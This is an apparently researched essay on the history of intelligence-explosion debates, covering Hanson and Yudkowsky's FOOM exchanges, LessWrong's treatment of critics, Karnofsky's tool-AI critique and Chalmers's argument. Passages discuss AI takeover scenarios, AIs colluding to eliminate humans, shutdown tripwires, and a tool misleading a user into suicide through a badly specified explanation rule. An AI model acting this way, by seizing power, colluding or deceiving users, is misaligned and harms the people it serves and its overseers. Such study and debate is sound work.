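Yudkowsky responded to the Engelbart example by calling Engelbart "insufficiently recursive". Engelbart's tools made it easier to edit text and share documents, but most of the work of thinking happens inside the brain, which the tools did not improve. On Yudkowsky's account, this is why Engelbart failed, and someone else would have to improve thinking itself to succeed. Hanson replied that economies are already full of feedback loops. More people produce more inventions, and cheaper transport allows larger and more efficient industries, yet these loops had usually added up to steady exponential growth, and no single group had taken over the world.

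Hanson also checked Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the designing process matter most, the biggest jumps should coincide with them. In June 2008 he listed five major events in the fossil record and found that perhaps two matched the kind of improvement Yudkowsky ranked second in importance, and none matched the kind he ranked first. The jumps in growth from humans, farming and industry were of similar size, although the theory seemed to imply that the first was much larger. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers.

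Yudkowsky replied that population and economic output are the wrong things to measure. A new kind of wolf that was 20% better at hunting but needed 10% more food might replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves overall. Evolution would have produced a better design, but population figures would not show the improvement. That is a fair point, but it leaves the theory hard to test, and Hanson said he had little reason to believe a theory with no connection to the historical record. Yudkowsky said he was making only loose, qualitative predictions, which need less evidence. But the claim that one project might overtake the whole world within weeks is a strong one, even when worded loosely.

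They also disagreed about why humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees. Hanson thought the reason was that language let humans pass on what they learned. He argued that culture brings little benefit until it reaches a threshold, which chimpanzees never reached, so humans didn't need a much better brain design to pull ahead. If humans won by sharing knowledge, a community of AIs that traded discoveries might well beat a single AI working alone.

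### The argument over method

A dispute about which concepts to trust underlay many of these exchanges. Hanson relied on the economics of growth because thousands of researchers had tested its ideas on many different cases. He wanted Yudkowsky to test the concept of "optimisation power" on familiar problems before applying it to superintelligence, and wrote that "far is just the wrong place to try new things".

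Yudkowsky objected that economists had tested their models only on people with ordinary human brains. He asked whether the past fifty years would have gone at the same pace if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest computer chips. Hanson replied that every model leaves something out, and that this did not make an untested model better. By late November he was asking whether he had "completely failed to communicate".

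Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about the weakness in the other's method, but the two methods suit different questions. Hanson's evidence from past growth is a good guide to whether one project can keep its lead, because AI companies still buy supplies, sell products and lose secrets as other companies do. It is a much worse guide to how quickly AI would improve once machines replaced the researchers, because nothing like that has happened before. Yudkowsky's reasoning about causes suits that question better, though he could not use it to calculate how fast the improvement would be.

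They also talked past each other about speed. Much of Yudkowsky's case was about how quickly a self-improving AI could advance, but Hanson already expected an economy that doubled every month, and rapid progress does not by itself put one AI far ahead of the others. In 2011 an audience member got both men to agree that, all else equal, faster progress by one AI makes a local takeoff more likely. Hanson added that speed matters only relative to the surroundings, because a year is a very long time in an economy that doubles monthly.

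Hanson's arguments about leaks did little to answer Yudkowsky's underlying worry. Many competing AIs could leave humans behind as surely as a single AI could, and they might agree to get rid of humans. Hanson thought such an agreement unlikely because AIs would need laws and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily exterminate humans without damaging those institutions. Yudkowsky thought that human cooperation rests largely on a sense of honour, which AIs might not have.

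### The live debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first to have an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Hanson argued against it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were generous to each other. Yudkowsky told the audience that Hanson was the strongest critic of a local intelligence explosion "by around an order of magnitude". Hanson said there was a chance that Yudkowsky was right and that he was glad someone was working on it. He objected to how much attention the scenario got, and attributed that attention partly to its resemblance to a Bond film in which the villain invents everything on a private island.

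The clearest exchange was about what intelligence is. Hanson compared it to the quality of a city. New York is great because of thousands of small things, not any one part. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine designed to do a particular job. If intelligence is like a city, no single team can suddenly build a much better one, but if it is like a car, a team with a new design might well do so.

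Yudkowsky also conceded a point about competition. He cited Shulman's argument that a company whose emulations ran 10% faster than anyone else's would soon take the whole market. Hanson answered that being 10% better at one thing is rarely a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky had just mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst still took ten years to close. He said he would concede the point "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient". This was a larger concession than it sounded, because any AI company would have to compete in real markets.

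The audience began with 45 votes for the motion and 40 against, and ended with 32 for and 33 against. Many more people were undecided at the end. Hanson had won by this measure, but he put "won" in quotation marks himself and pointed out that people with unusual views tend to win debates of this kind.

### The book and its sequel

MIRI's book includes Hanson's side of the debate as well as that of its own researcher, Yudkowsky. It reprints Hanson's posts, his comments under Yudkowsky's posts, and the essay he wrote after the live debate, which replies to six of Yudkowsky's arguments and then gives five of Hanson's own. Readers can therefore check what Hanson said without relying on Yudkowsky's account. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, had asked Sotala for the summary in 2012, according to the Alignment Forum's page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The summary also sets out Hanson's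 position at length. But Yudkowsky has the last word, in a technical report that forms the final chapter and takes up about a fifth of the book.

The debate did not satisfy every sceptic. In a short post, Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson about how a superintelligence would develop, but was surprised that he found one plausible at all, arguing that "Observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination". Although Hanson was a critic, he shared many of Yudkowsky's assumptions, which helps to explain how the two could argue in such detail.

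Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the dispute more rigorous in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked what an AI would gain by investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He borrowed the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first human-made chain reaction, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If some of the neutrons had not come out after a delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and the time it takes to reinvest it.

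He described three possibilities:

| Return on reinvested intelligence | Reason to expect it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1, a "fizzle" | Many problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain | AI improves itself a little and then stalls |
| *k* slightly above 1, a "combustion" | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades | Growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy |
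| *k* far above 1, with quick reinvestment, an "explosion" | Human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step | One AI may outgrow everyone else |

Yudkowsky attributed the second view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Yudkowsky's *k* differs from the ratio r in the earlier growth model, because a *k* just above 1 gives steady exponential growth, which that model produces when r is close to 1.

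The report addresses the objection from diminishing returns more directly than Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves had. Yudkowsky listed evidence on both sides. Giving a chess program exponentially more computing power raised its rating only linearly, but better programs had helped a great deal. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, while using about a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky also suspected that exponentially more investment in science was producing roughly constant progress in many fields, which would support Hanson's earlier point that discoveries get harder.

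One of Yudkowsky's replies was that human engineers could not have made computers exponentially better if improvements got harder fast enough to prevent an explosion. That would be true if the number of engineers had stayed the same, but it grew. In the growth model with r = 0.5, an explosion is impossible, yet technology still doubles every two years if research effort doubles every year. Yudkowsky gave better evidence in the same report, noting that the power of Intel's chips had grown faster than its spending on research. This suggests that r was above 1 for chips, although Intel also benefited from research that other organisations paid for, and better chips are only one part of better AI.

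Yudkowsky also revived the argument about halving that he had abandoned in 1998, but only as a hint that research should go substantially faster when researchers can speed themselves up, no longer as a forecast. He added a caveat to his evidence from human evolution, acknowledging that selection for intelligence had almost certainly become stronger over time, which could have hidden a rise in difficulty.

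Yudkowsky gave Hanson a good deal of credit in the report. He named Hanson as the main defender of forecasting from past growth, quoted him at length and warned readers not to confuse his position with Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky had criticised Hanson's economic model for leaving out faster and better-designed minds. Hanson responded to a draft that leaving a factor out of a model did not mean he thought it negligible, and Yudkowsky printed the response in a footnote.

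Hanson's influence on Yudkowsky is clearest in the discussion of whether one AI or many would take off. Yudkowsky argued that the most advanced country does not keep pulling further ahead because knowledge crosses borders, which is Hanson's argument about leaks. He added that chess programs had improved faster once developers began to share their code. He wrote that this and Hanson's reasoning had "shifted me significantly toward thinking that the ecological scenario is not completely unthinkable", referring to a scenario in which many AIs improve together. He still expected a single winner, mainly because he thought the returns on reinvested intelligence would be large enough to outweigh everything else.

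That was a real but small change of mind, credited to the critic by name. Neither man gave up his main conclusion after five years of argument. Both knew the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions cannot go on disagreeing, and Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that their failure to agree was "really quite embarrassing".

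When Yudkowsky announced the report, he called it a "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to the debate and said he hoped economists would take up its open problems. Ten years later, Davidson published a detailed takeoff model of the kind Yudkowsky had asked for.

### Later verdicts

Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, in a passage that RationalWiki's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes. He said he had always found it plausible that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people. But he could not accept that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources might go within weeks from being weaker than a single person to taking over the world. He said growth might be uneven, but "this degree of unevenness seems implausibly extreme".

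The two argued again in October 2017, after Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and within days was stronger than any human. Yudkowsky took it as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple design had succeeded without the knowledge that players had built up over centuries. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that success at it is little evidence of how many different tools a general intelligence would need. In 2023 he still thought that a foom required a series of unlikely assumptions. Yudkowsky has said that events turned out even further from Hanson's view than Yudkowsky's own view was, though he also admitted in 2023 that simply making language models bigger had gone further, with GPT-4, than he expected.

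Language models support parts of both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions. They learned from a vast amount of human writing, large companies built them at great expense, and competitors have repeatedly caught up with the leader within months. This is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's scenario of a brain in a basement, and it also fits the gradual takeoff that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later defended. But one general design now handles tasks for which Hanson expected many separate tools, and it arrived well before the brain emulations that he thought would come first.

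## 2009 to 2012: LessWrong's rules for criticism and the critiques of the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong to teach people to reason better. Its core texts were the Sequences, several hundred essays on reasoning, science and AI, most of which he had first published on Overcoming Bias. They include rules for handling disagreement, so the site's treatment of its critics can be compared with its founder's own standards.

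### The rules

In *Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points* (2007), Yudkowsky observed that people who question their own beliefs tend to attack the points they already know how to defend, so they feel self-critical but learn nothing. He told readers to look for the doubt that hurts most and imagine what an intelligent opponent would say to their first reply, and then to their second.

*Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007) argues that every idea attracts some foolish supporters, so refuting them proves nothing about the idea, and an honest critic takes on the best arguments of its strongest advocates. In *The Least Convenient Possible World* (2009), the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to repair the flaws in an opponent's example instead of using them to avoid the question. Luke Muehlhauser, who joined the Singularity Institute's staff in September 2011 and became its director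 that November, went further in an October 2011 post and recommended improving an opponent's argument before trying to refute it.

In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* (2007), Yudkowsky also warned his readers that any group with an unusual goal, including their own, drifts towards cultish behaviour as naturally as differences in temperature even out. He argued that only constant effort prevents this, and that a good cause needs as much effort as a bad one.

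Yudkowsky illustrated the rule about strong opponents by saying that anyone who wanted to refute the intelligence explosion had to challenge Bostrom's arguments or his own recent ones. That is fair up to a point, but Yudkowsky's arguments were scattered over hundreds of blog posts, so the rule also made it easy to tell critics that they had not read enough to be worth answering.

### Experts who had not read the arguments

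In 2009 a panel of AI researchers, convened by the field's main American professional body under its president Eric Horvitz, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. During a question session on LessWrong late that year, Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on why such people disagreed with him. Yudkowsky replied that he felt very little need to explain why someone who had not read his arguments disagreed. He said he knew of no academics except Hanson, Bostrom and Bostrom's colleagues who had even tried to consider them, and he expected that the others had made snap judgements.

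He said he would pay attention to critics who drew his feedback loop, drew a different one, and showed that theirs fitted the historical evidence equally well, even if they had read none of his work. He named Chalmers as an outsider who had analyzed the problem piece by piece and would have earned a serious reply if he had disagreed about takeoff.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had not written up his main arguments in a compact, standard form, sent them to journals or asked any of the panel for their reasons. Each side would therefore wait for the other, he said, and no conversation would take place. Yudkowsky answered that senior researchers would probably ignore him even if he made a huge effort. If Horvitz did come to him with questions, Yudkowsky said, he would point him to a book chapter and take whatever time he needed to organise the relevant posts with summaries.

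Yudkowsky was right to ask for reasons, since the panel had published its verdict with hardly any argument, and readers can learn little from a verdict alone. But under his own rule about weak points, he should have gone further. The panel's specialists doubted his central forecast, so they were an obvious source for the most damaging objection to it, and he could easily have emailed Horvitz.

Among LessWrong's members, the same attitude became a stock reply, "read the Sequences". Some linked to the one relevant essay, but anyone who took the reply literally faced weeks of reading.

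### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

Ben Goertzel was a critic with close ties to the institute. He was trying to build general AI himself, and the institute had funded some of his work and employed him as its director of research. In October 2010 he published a blog essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The idea in the title was that anyone who built advanced general AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race.

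Goertzel said that he had never found a clear written argument for this, so he put one together from conversations and scattered posts. It had four parts:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
- A fast takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
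- A fast takeoff that starts from anything short of a provably friendly AI would probably be fatal.

He accepted the first point but thought it irrelevant, because no engineer picks a mind at random. He doubted that human values were so fragile, given how much they had changed over history without collapsing. He thought a fast takeoff was possible, but did not expect one until a machine had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. He expected progress to that level to be gradual, which would give researchers time to study weaker systems and base a theory of AI ethics on what they saw.

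That last argument bears directly on the intelligence explosion, but Goertzel had no more evidence for a gradual path than the institute had for a sudden one. His complaint that the institute had not written out its case was harder to answer. Hanson had made the same complaint the year before, and Muehlhauser, the institute's next director, came to agree with it. In 2012 Muehlhauser published written dialogues on LessWrong with Goertzel and with Pei Wang, an AI researcher who was just as doubtful.

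### A list of criticisms, and what it left out

Muehlhauser had already tried to collect objections in one place. In *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, posted in November 2011 under his username, lukeprog (2011), he asked readers to suggest objections and cite the original sources. The list grew to thirteen headings, each with a quotation from a critic and a short response.

The choice of critics was poor. Eight of the seventeen quotations came from a single magazine feature in which technology celebrities each gave a few sentences on the singularity. One of them, the chip executive T. J. Rodgers, compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life and said that "if it were there, we would have seen it by now". The entire response was "Not true." Other entries were more substantial. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, argued that a machine must learn each field by experience, which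 takes time however clever it is. The response was that a machine spread across the internet could learn from billions of copies of itself at once.

One reader called the objections terrible and asked where the good ones were. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, suggested retitling the post "Criticisms of Criticisms of intelligence explosion". Another reader, Giles, disliked that every criticism came with a rebuttal, because it gave the impression that Muehlhauser wouldn't post a criticism until he had an answer ready. Giles wanted him to write the most convincing attack he could and put the replies on another page, which was much the same as what Muehlhauser had recommended to others a month earlier.

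Muehlhauser did accept additions to the list. When a reader complained of "too much theory, not enough empirical evidence", he added the objection and largely conceded it, writing that the existing evidence was old and incomplete and that even the papers then in progress would not be enough. He also agreed that the early entries were weak. The surviving page includes quotations from Hanson and two other informed sceptics alongside those from celebrities.

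The best objection in the comments on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* came from a reader called antigonus. He defined f(x, y) as the difficulty a designer of intelligence x has in building a mind of intelligence y. An explosion requires f(x, x + 1), the difficulty of building something slightly smarter than yourself, to fall quickly as x rises. Advocates usually offered evidence only that smarter designers are better at building any given mind. Chalmers, for example, had noted that an average person can't design a computer, while Alan Turing could. But Turing's computer was far less intelligent than Turing, so the example shows only how hard it is to build something stupider than yourself.

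Antigonus gave a function that separates the two claims, f(x, y) = e^(y² − x²). For any fixed y, a smarter designer finds the job easier, just as advocates say. Put y = x + 1, however, and the difficulty becomes e^(2x + 1):

| Designer's intelligence x | Difficulty of building x − 1 | Difficulty of building x + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 148 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 1,097 |

Each step up is about seven times harder than the one before, even though each designer is better than the last at every task. The function is invented, and antigonus did not claim that real AI behaves like this. He used it to show that "smarter minds are better at designing minds" does not imply an explosion, and he complained that advocates, including Bostrom, often wrote as if it did.

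Other readers took the argument seriously. One replied that human evolution had raised intelligence by trial and error and might have continued to do so. Another objected that human brains could be close to the limit of their basic design. A third argued that the curve hardly mattered, since people could run a merely human-level AI a million times faster and make trillions of copies. This last reply is serious, but it requires an enormous amount of hardware, and a large workforce can still face steeply rising difficulty. Muehlhauser never gave the objection its own heading on his list. Yudkowsky took up the underlying problem in his 2013 report on returns to intelligence.

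LessWrong Wiki's *Perspectives on intelligence explosion* was more useful to a reader who wanted to hear the other side. It links to fourteen critical pieces or collections, including Goertzel's essay, several posts by Hanson and *Three arguments against the singularity* by the novelist Charles Stross, and mostly presents them without rebuttal. It also links to an interview, noting that some people at the institute felt it had represented them poorly.

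### Kruel and Szabo

The wiki also describes Alexander Kruel's writing as "generally critical". Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, was LessWrong's most persistent internal sceptic. In August 2010 he asked on the site whether he should believe what the institute claimed. Later, in his spare time, he emailed AI researchers a set of questions and posted their answers on LessWrong. One question was how likely a human-level AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. Hanson had urged Yudkowsky to do this kind of outreach to experts.

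Kruel said he wrote thousands of words of argument and never got a convincing reply. He argued that the case for danger depended entirely on a huge jump in capability, and said nobody could tell him when a system like IBM's quiz-playing Watson, improved step by step, would become a threat. He thought the institute's supporters kept their claims too vague to refute and then criticized his objections for being unspecific.

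Kruel's opponents, however, said he attacked positions the institute did not hold, such as the idea that its main argument was about minds picked at random, and they referred him to papers that set out its actual argument. They found his analogies interesting but unpersuasive, and noted that he often treated the fact that a scenario sounded ridiculous as evidence against it. Several accused him of quoting Yudkowsky out of context. But not everyone dismissed him. When one member answered a weaker claim than Kruel had made, another, who also thought Kruel overconfident, told that member to engage with his actual argument.

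In November 2014 Kruel announced that he wanted to stop, because the quarrel had turned into a flame war and was affecting his health. He denied ever misrepresenting anyone on purpose, but admitted he had written much of his criticism in a hurry and had probably got things wrong. He offered to add the institute's replies to his posts. Both accounts are partly true. Kruel mixed good questions with careless ones, which made it easy to answer only the careless ones.

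Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, dissented on friendlier terms. He knew the LessWrong regular Wei Dai from the 1990s mailing lists where both had developed their digital money designs. In a 2011 blog post, Szabo argued that specialised programs beat general ones at almost any particular task, so he expected many separate advances rather than a single machine that pulled ahead in everything. In *Pascal's scams* (2012), he warned against movements that ask people to worry about very improbable events with vast consequences. He argued that such small probabilities usually reflect a lack of evidence, unlike the known odds of a lottery. His first argument was close to Hanson's and has held up about as well. His second criticised a style of reasoning that Yudkowsky also rejected, though some of the institute's supporters relied on it when asking for donations.

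### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky was co-director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and readers had repeatedly asked him to assess the Singularity Institute. GiveWell (2010) had called it a shame that so many people laughed off discussion of the enormous risks and benefits of AI, but did not think the institute a strong choice for donors. Over the next two years, Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff, read nearly everything they referred him to and argued at length with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute.

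In May 2012 he published the result on LessWrong. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) listed three main objections to the institute's argument and several more to the institute itself. He had shown Muehlhauser a draft. Others who read it in advance included Kruel and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

The institute argued that a future general AI would probably pursue some fixed goal and would be too powerful for people to stop, so researchers had to work out in advance how to give it a goal compatible with human values. Yudkowsky called an AI with such a goal a Friendly AI.

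Karnofsky's first objection was that this plan would probably fail even if the institute carried it out well. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if builders switched on an AI and let it reshape the world, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof that it was friendly. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way. By the institute's own reasoning, one small error could be fatal, and he quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where experts regularly find errors in security proofs despite decades of practice at writing them.

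Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the best option itself. Karnofsky argued that almost all existing software could run as a tool, so people should expect that general AI could too. He thought a very capable tool could even help researchers solve the problem of friendliness before anyone built an agent.

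Some advocates had told Karnofsky that a general AI would arise by rewriting its own code and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He disputed both steps. He argued that self-improving programs had rarely led to explosive improvement so far, and that a tool could take part in a cycle of improvement that stopped after a fixed number of rounds and produced a better tool. He also thought any software able to improve itself in the relevant way would already be useful as a tool.

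Karnofsky could imagine a sudden leap past human ability and still doubt that recursive self-improvement would cause it. In his exchange with Tallinn, he noted that computers, without rewriting their own code, had surpassed people at arithmetic almost overnight once engineers knew how to program it. He thought the same could happen with prediction.

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario needed many separate things to be true, in particular a sudden jump to general AI, for which he had seen no public argument he found adequate. If specialised programs kept improving gradually, he argued, they would change the world, and people's ability to prepare, before general AI arrived. Any theory of friendliness written in 2012 would then be obsolete. In the transcript published by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn suggested that researchers design "tripwires" to shut down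 a misbehaving AI, and Karnofsky compared such work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

He was harsher about the organisation, which he said had few impressive endorsements, no clear measures of success, and staff who spent much of their time on things other than AI. It had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for 2009. He also wrote that it seemed to conclude that people who rejected its arguments were less rational, when it should have sharpened or re-examined the arguments.

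Karnofsky had also read the great majority of the Sequences, which ran to more than a million words by Muehlhauser's count, and the debate with Hanson. He enjoyed them but found little that bore on his three points. Supporters had previously attributed his doubts to a layman's misunderstanding, but the reading they recommended did not answer his objections, so he was right not to wait for someone better informed to raise them.

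He also told the institute how to change his mind. He said he could not promise to read every comment, but he would read an official reply of up to 50,000 words.

### How LessWrong took it

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* soon had more votes than any other post in LessWrong's history. In the comments, a leading contributor wrote that he would now laugh harder than ever at anyone who called the site a cult that suppresses dissent. Many commenters who still supported the institute thanked Karnofsky for the care he had taken.

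In his first comment, Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky and called the post the second attempt at informed criticism of the institute, after Hanson's. Wei Dai objected that other members had already raised many of the same points on LessWrong, including the one about cryptography that Karnofsky had quoted. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested that the institute respond to a shortage of good critics by working on its arguments first, because they were so hard to pin down. Muehlhauser said he very much agreed.

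The talk of cults also brought renewed attention to the case of Roko, a member whose 2010 post imagined a future AI that would punish people for not having helped to build it. Yudkowsky had deleted the post, saying at the time that the idea could give readers nightmares and give such an AI a motive for blackmail. He did not cite disagreement with anyone's forecasts as a reason.

In the same thread, Wei Dai corrected a factual mistake by Yudkowsky, who thanked him and withdrew the claim. Another member then admitted that he had noticed the mistake too but had been afraid to mention it, which Wei Dai found disturbing. Yudkowsky replied that he was reluctant to accept how much harder his criticism now hit people than it had when he was twelve. A regular also said he had turned down an invitation to become a research associate of the institute, partly because he would have felt less free to criticise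 it. LessWrong's members gave the site's highest score to a polished critique by an outsider with an established reputation, but some of them found it much harder to tell Yudkowsky that he was wrong.

### The replies on tool AI

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) thanked Karnofsky for a "rare gift" and concentrated on the second objection. He mainly argued that a tool sounds safe only as long as its designers describe it in English. Google Maps works because a route is easy to score and display. A machine that planned cures or economic policy would need several things that could each go wrong: a model of the world, a way to search through more plans than it could check individually, an understanding of what the user wants, and a way to explain its choice.

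He used the last as an example. An accurate explanation of why a chess computer recommends a move would be a tree of billions of positions. If a machine has to produce plans that people can understand, its designers must write a rule for what counts as a good explanation, and the machine may satisfy the rule in a way they did not intend. In a case adapted from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

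Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural form of software, noting that cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy and sell without anyone's approval. He rejected the claim that the institute had neglected an obvious solution, since Good, Minsky, Vinge and Kurzweil had all thought about dangerous AI and none of them had settled on building tools. He concluded that building a safe tool would take nearly the same specialists as building a safe agent, and that the institute's purpose was to train such specialists.

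In his reply, Yudkowsky directly answered one part of the objection, Karnofsky's argument that nothing in a tool would give it a reason to deceive. He showed that a tool with a badly specified rule for explanations could mislead people without any motive. He did not show that tools are as dangerous as agents. A person who reads a bad plan can still refuse to follow it, and Yudkowsky had said in the earlier comments that he did not wholly deny a difference in safety. He said little about recursive self-improvement, except that a smarter-than-human machine that did not improve itself seemed unlikely but not impossible.

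Others had found a more practical weakness. Tallinn pointed out that a tool is unstable because anybody can attach a simple program that keeps asking it for the best next step towards some goal and then carries out the answer. A computer administrator wrote in the comments that he routinely writes programs that answer a question and, once he trusts them, lets them act alone. Developers later did roughly the same with general language models. They built models that mainly answered questions, as Karnofsky had expected, and then connected them to other software and let them act.

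### What the institute conceded, and where Karnofsky ended up

Before the critique appeared, Muehlhauser acknowledged that its objections were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered by the institute in clear writing. Karnofsky quoted him at the top of the post. In the comments, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and three or four people checking its bank accounts, and it expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He described this as "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

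When Yudkowsky suggested that the improvements would have been impossible without more money, Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He wrote that most of them were cheap and came straight out of a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit, and that the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality". When he first telephoned the institute's advisers, he added, most of them said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. These statements conceded Karnofsky's charge. But the reforms began eight months before the post, so they show that Muehlhauser, the new director, agreed with Karnofsky, not that Karnofsky had persuaded him.

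Muehlhauser's longer reply, in July, conceded less about the argument. He agreed that building a Friendly AI was extremely hard, but said this counted against the plan only if there was a safer alternative, which returned the dispute to tool AI. In answer to the third objection, he denied that the institute depended on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most of the important work, with or without a fast takeoff, and that people would need experts on what those machines were likely to do. This was a sensible case for studying AI safety, but it did not defend the intelligence explosion, the idea behind the institute's name and much of its early writing, and Karnofsky still had no argument that the jump was likely.

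Karnofsky replied that a broader mission made the institute harder to fault on details but raised the standard it had to meet. Donors could judge a group that promised one specific result by that result, but they had to trust the overall ability of a group that promised to reduce AI risk in general. As evidence of that ability, Muehlhauser had cited the Sequences, the Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which had drawn mathematicians to the cause. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough, and GiveWell still did not recommend the institute.

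Karnofsky kept talking with the institute, which was now called MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him asking Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser who was doing what. By then MIRI had handed over the Summit and turned to mathematical workshops, so it looked much more like the narrow research group he had said would be easier to judge. In January 2014 Muehlhauser admitted that his last guess about Karnofsky's views had been wrong and asked him to explain them. Karnofsky answered, in a transcript by Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), that he was interested in global catastrophes generally and saw no reason to treat those that would end humanity separately.

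In September 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind on three important issues, one of which was the risk from AI. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which had made AI a priority. It gave MIRI $500,000 that year but stated strong reservations about MIRI's research. In 2021 he argued in a series of essays that AI able to automate science could transform the world within decades. He had been LessWrong's most effective critic in 2012, and he became an advocate and one of the movement's most important funders. He never endorsed the plan he had criticised, which was to prove an AI friendly and then switch it on.

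## 2009 to 2016: Philosophers invite critics into print

Hanson and Goertzel had both complained that the Singularity Institute never set out its case in one place. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, set out the case for the intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He had been interested in the idea since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory, and an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit led him to write about it. He called academics' resistance to the subject "a shame". He broke the argument into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Hofstadter commented on his draft, as did the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who later became one of his toughest critics in print.

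### Chalmers's argument

The argument has three steps:

- Human-level AI will exist before long.
- Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step also holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he gave it better than even odds before 2100. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) noted that on this timetable nobody now alive would see superintelligence unless people learned to live much longer. Chalmers did not defend Kurzweil's far bolder date of 2045.

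Chalmers gave two arguments for the first step. One was that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. The other was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The second step depends on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be either, since making an already accurate simulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and he expected one of these to take AI past the human level.

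The third step, the intelligence explosion itself, rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on, so that intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. He thought a 10% gain was more likely to lead to a larger one, but his evidence was the comparison between Turing and an average person that antigonus later criticised on LessWrong.

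The thesis is stated in generations of AI rather than years, so it would be true even if each AI took a century to design the next. Chalmers argued for speed separately, claiming that these AIs would run on hardware much faster than the brain. He also admitted that the thesis depends on how intelligence is measured, because a thesis that holds on one scale will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restated the argument without any general measure of intelligence. This version needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science.

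Chalmers then listed what could go wrong:

| Obstacle | How it would prevent an explosion | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, people cannot build anything smarter than themselves, or each gain leads to a smaller one | Diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of these, but evolution is unlikely to have stopped near a ceiling |
| Correlation | Programming ability explodes but other abilities do not follow | An open question, though enough abilities would probably follow |
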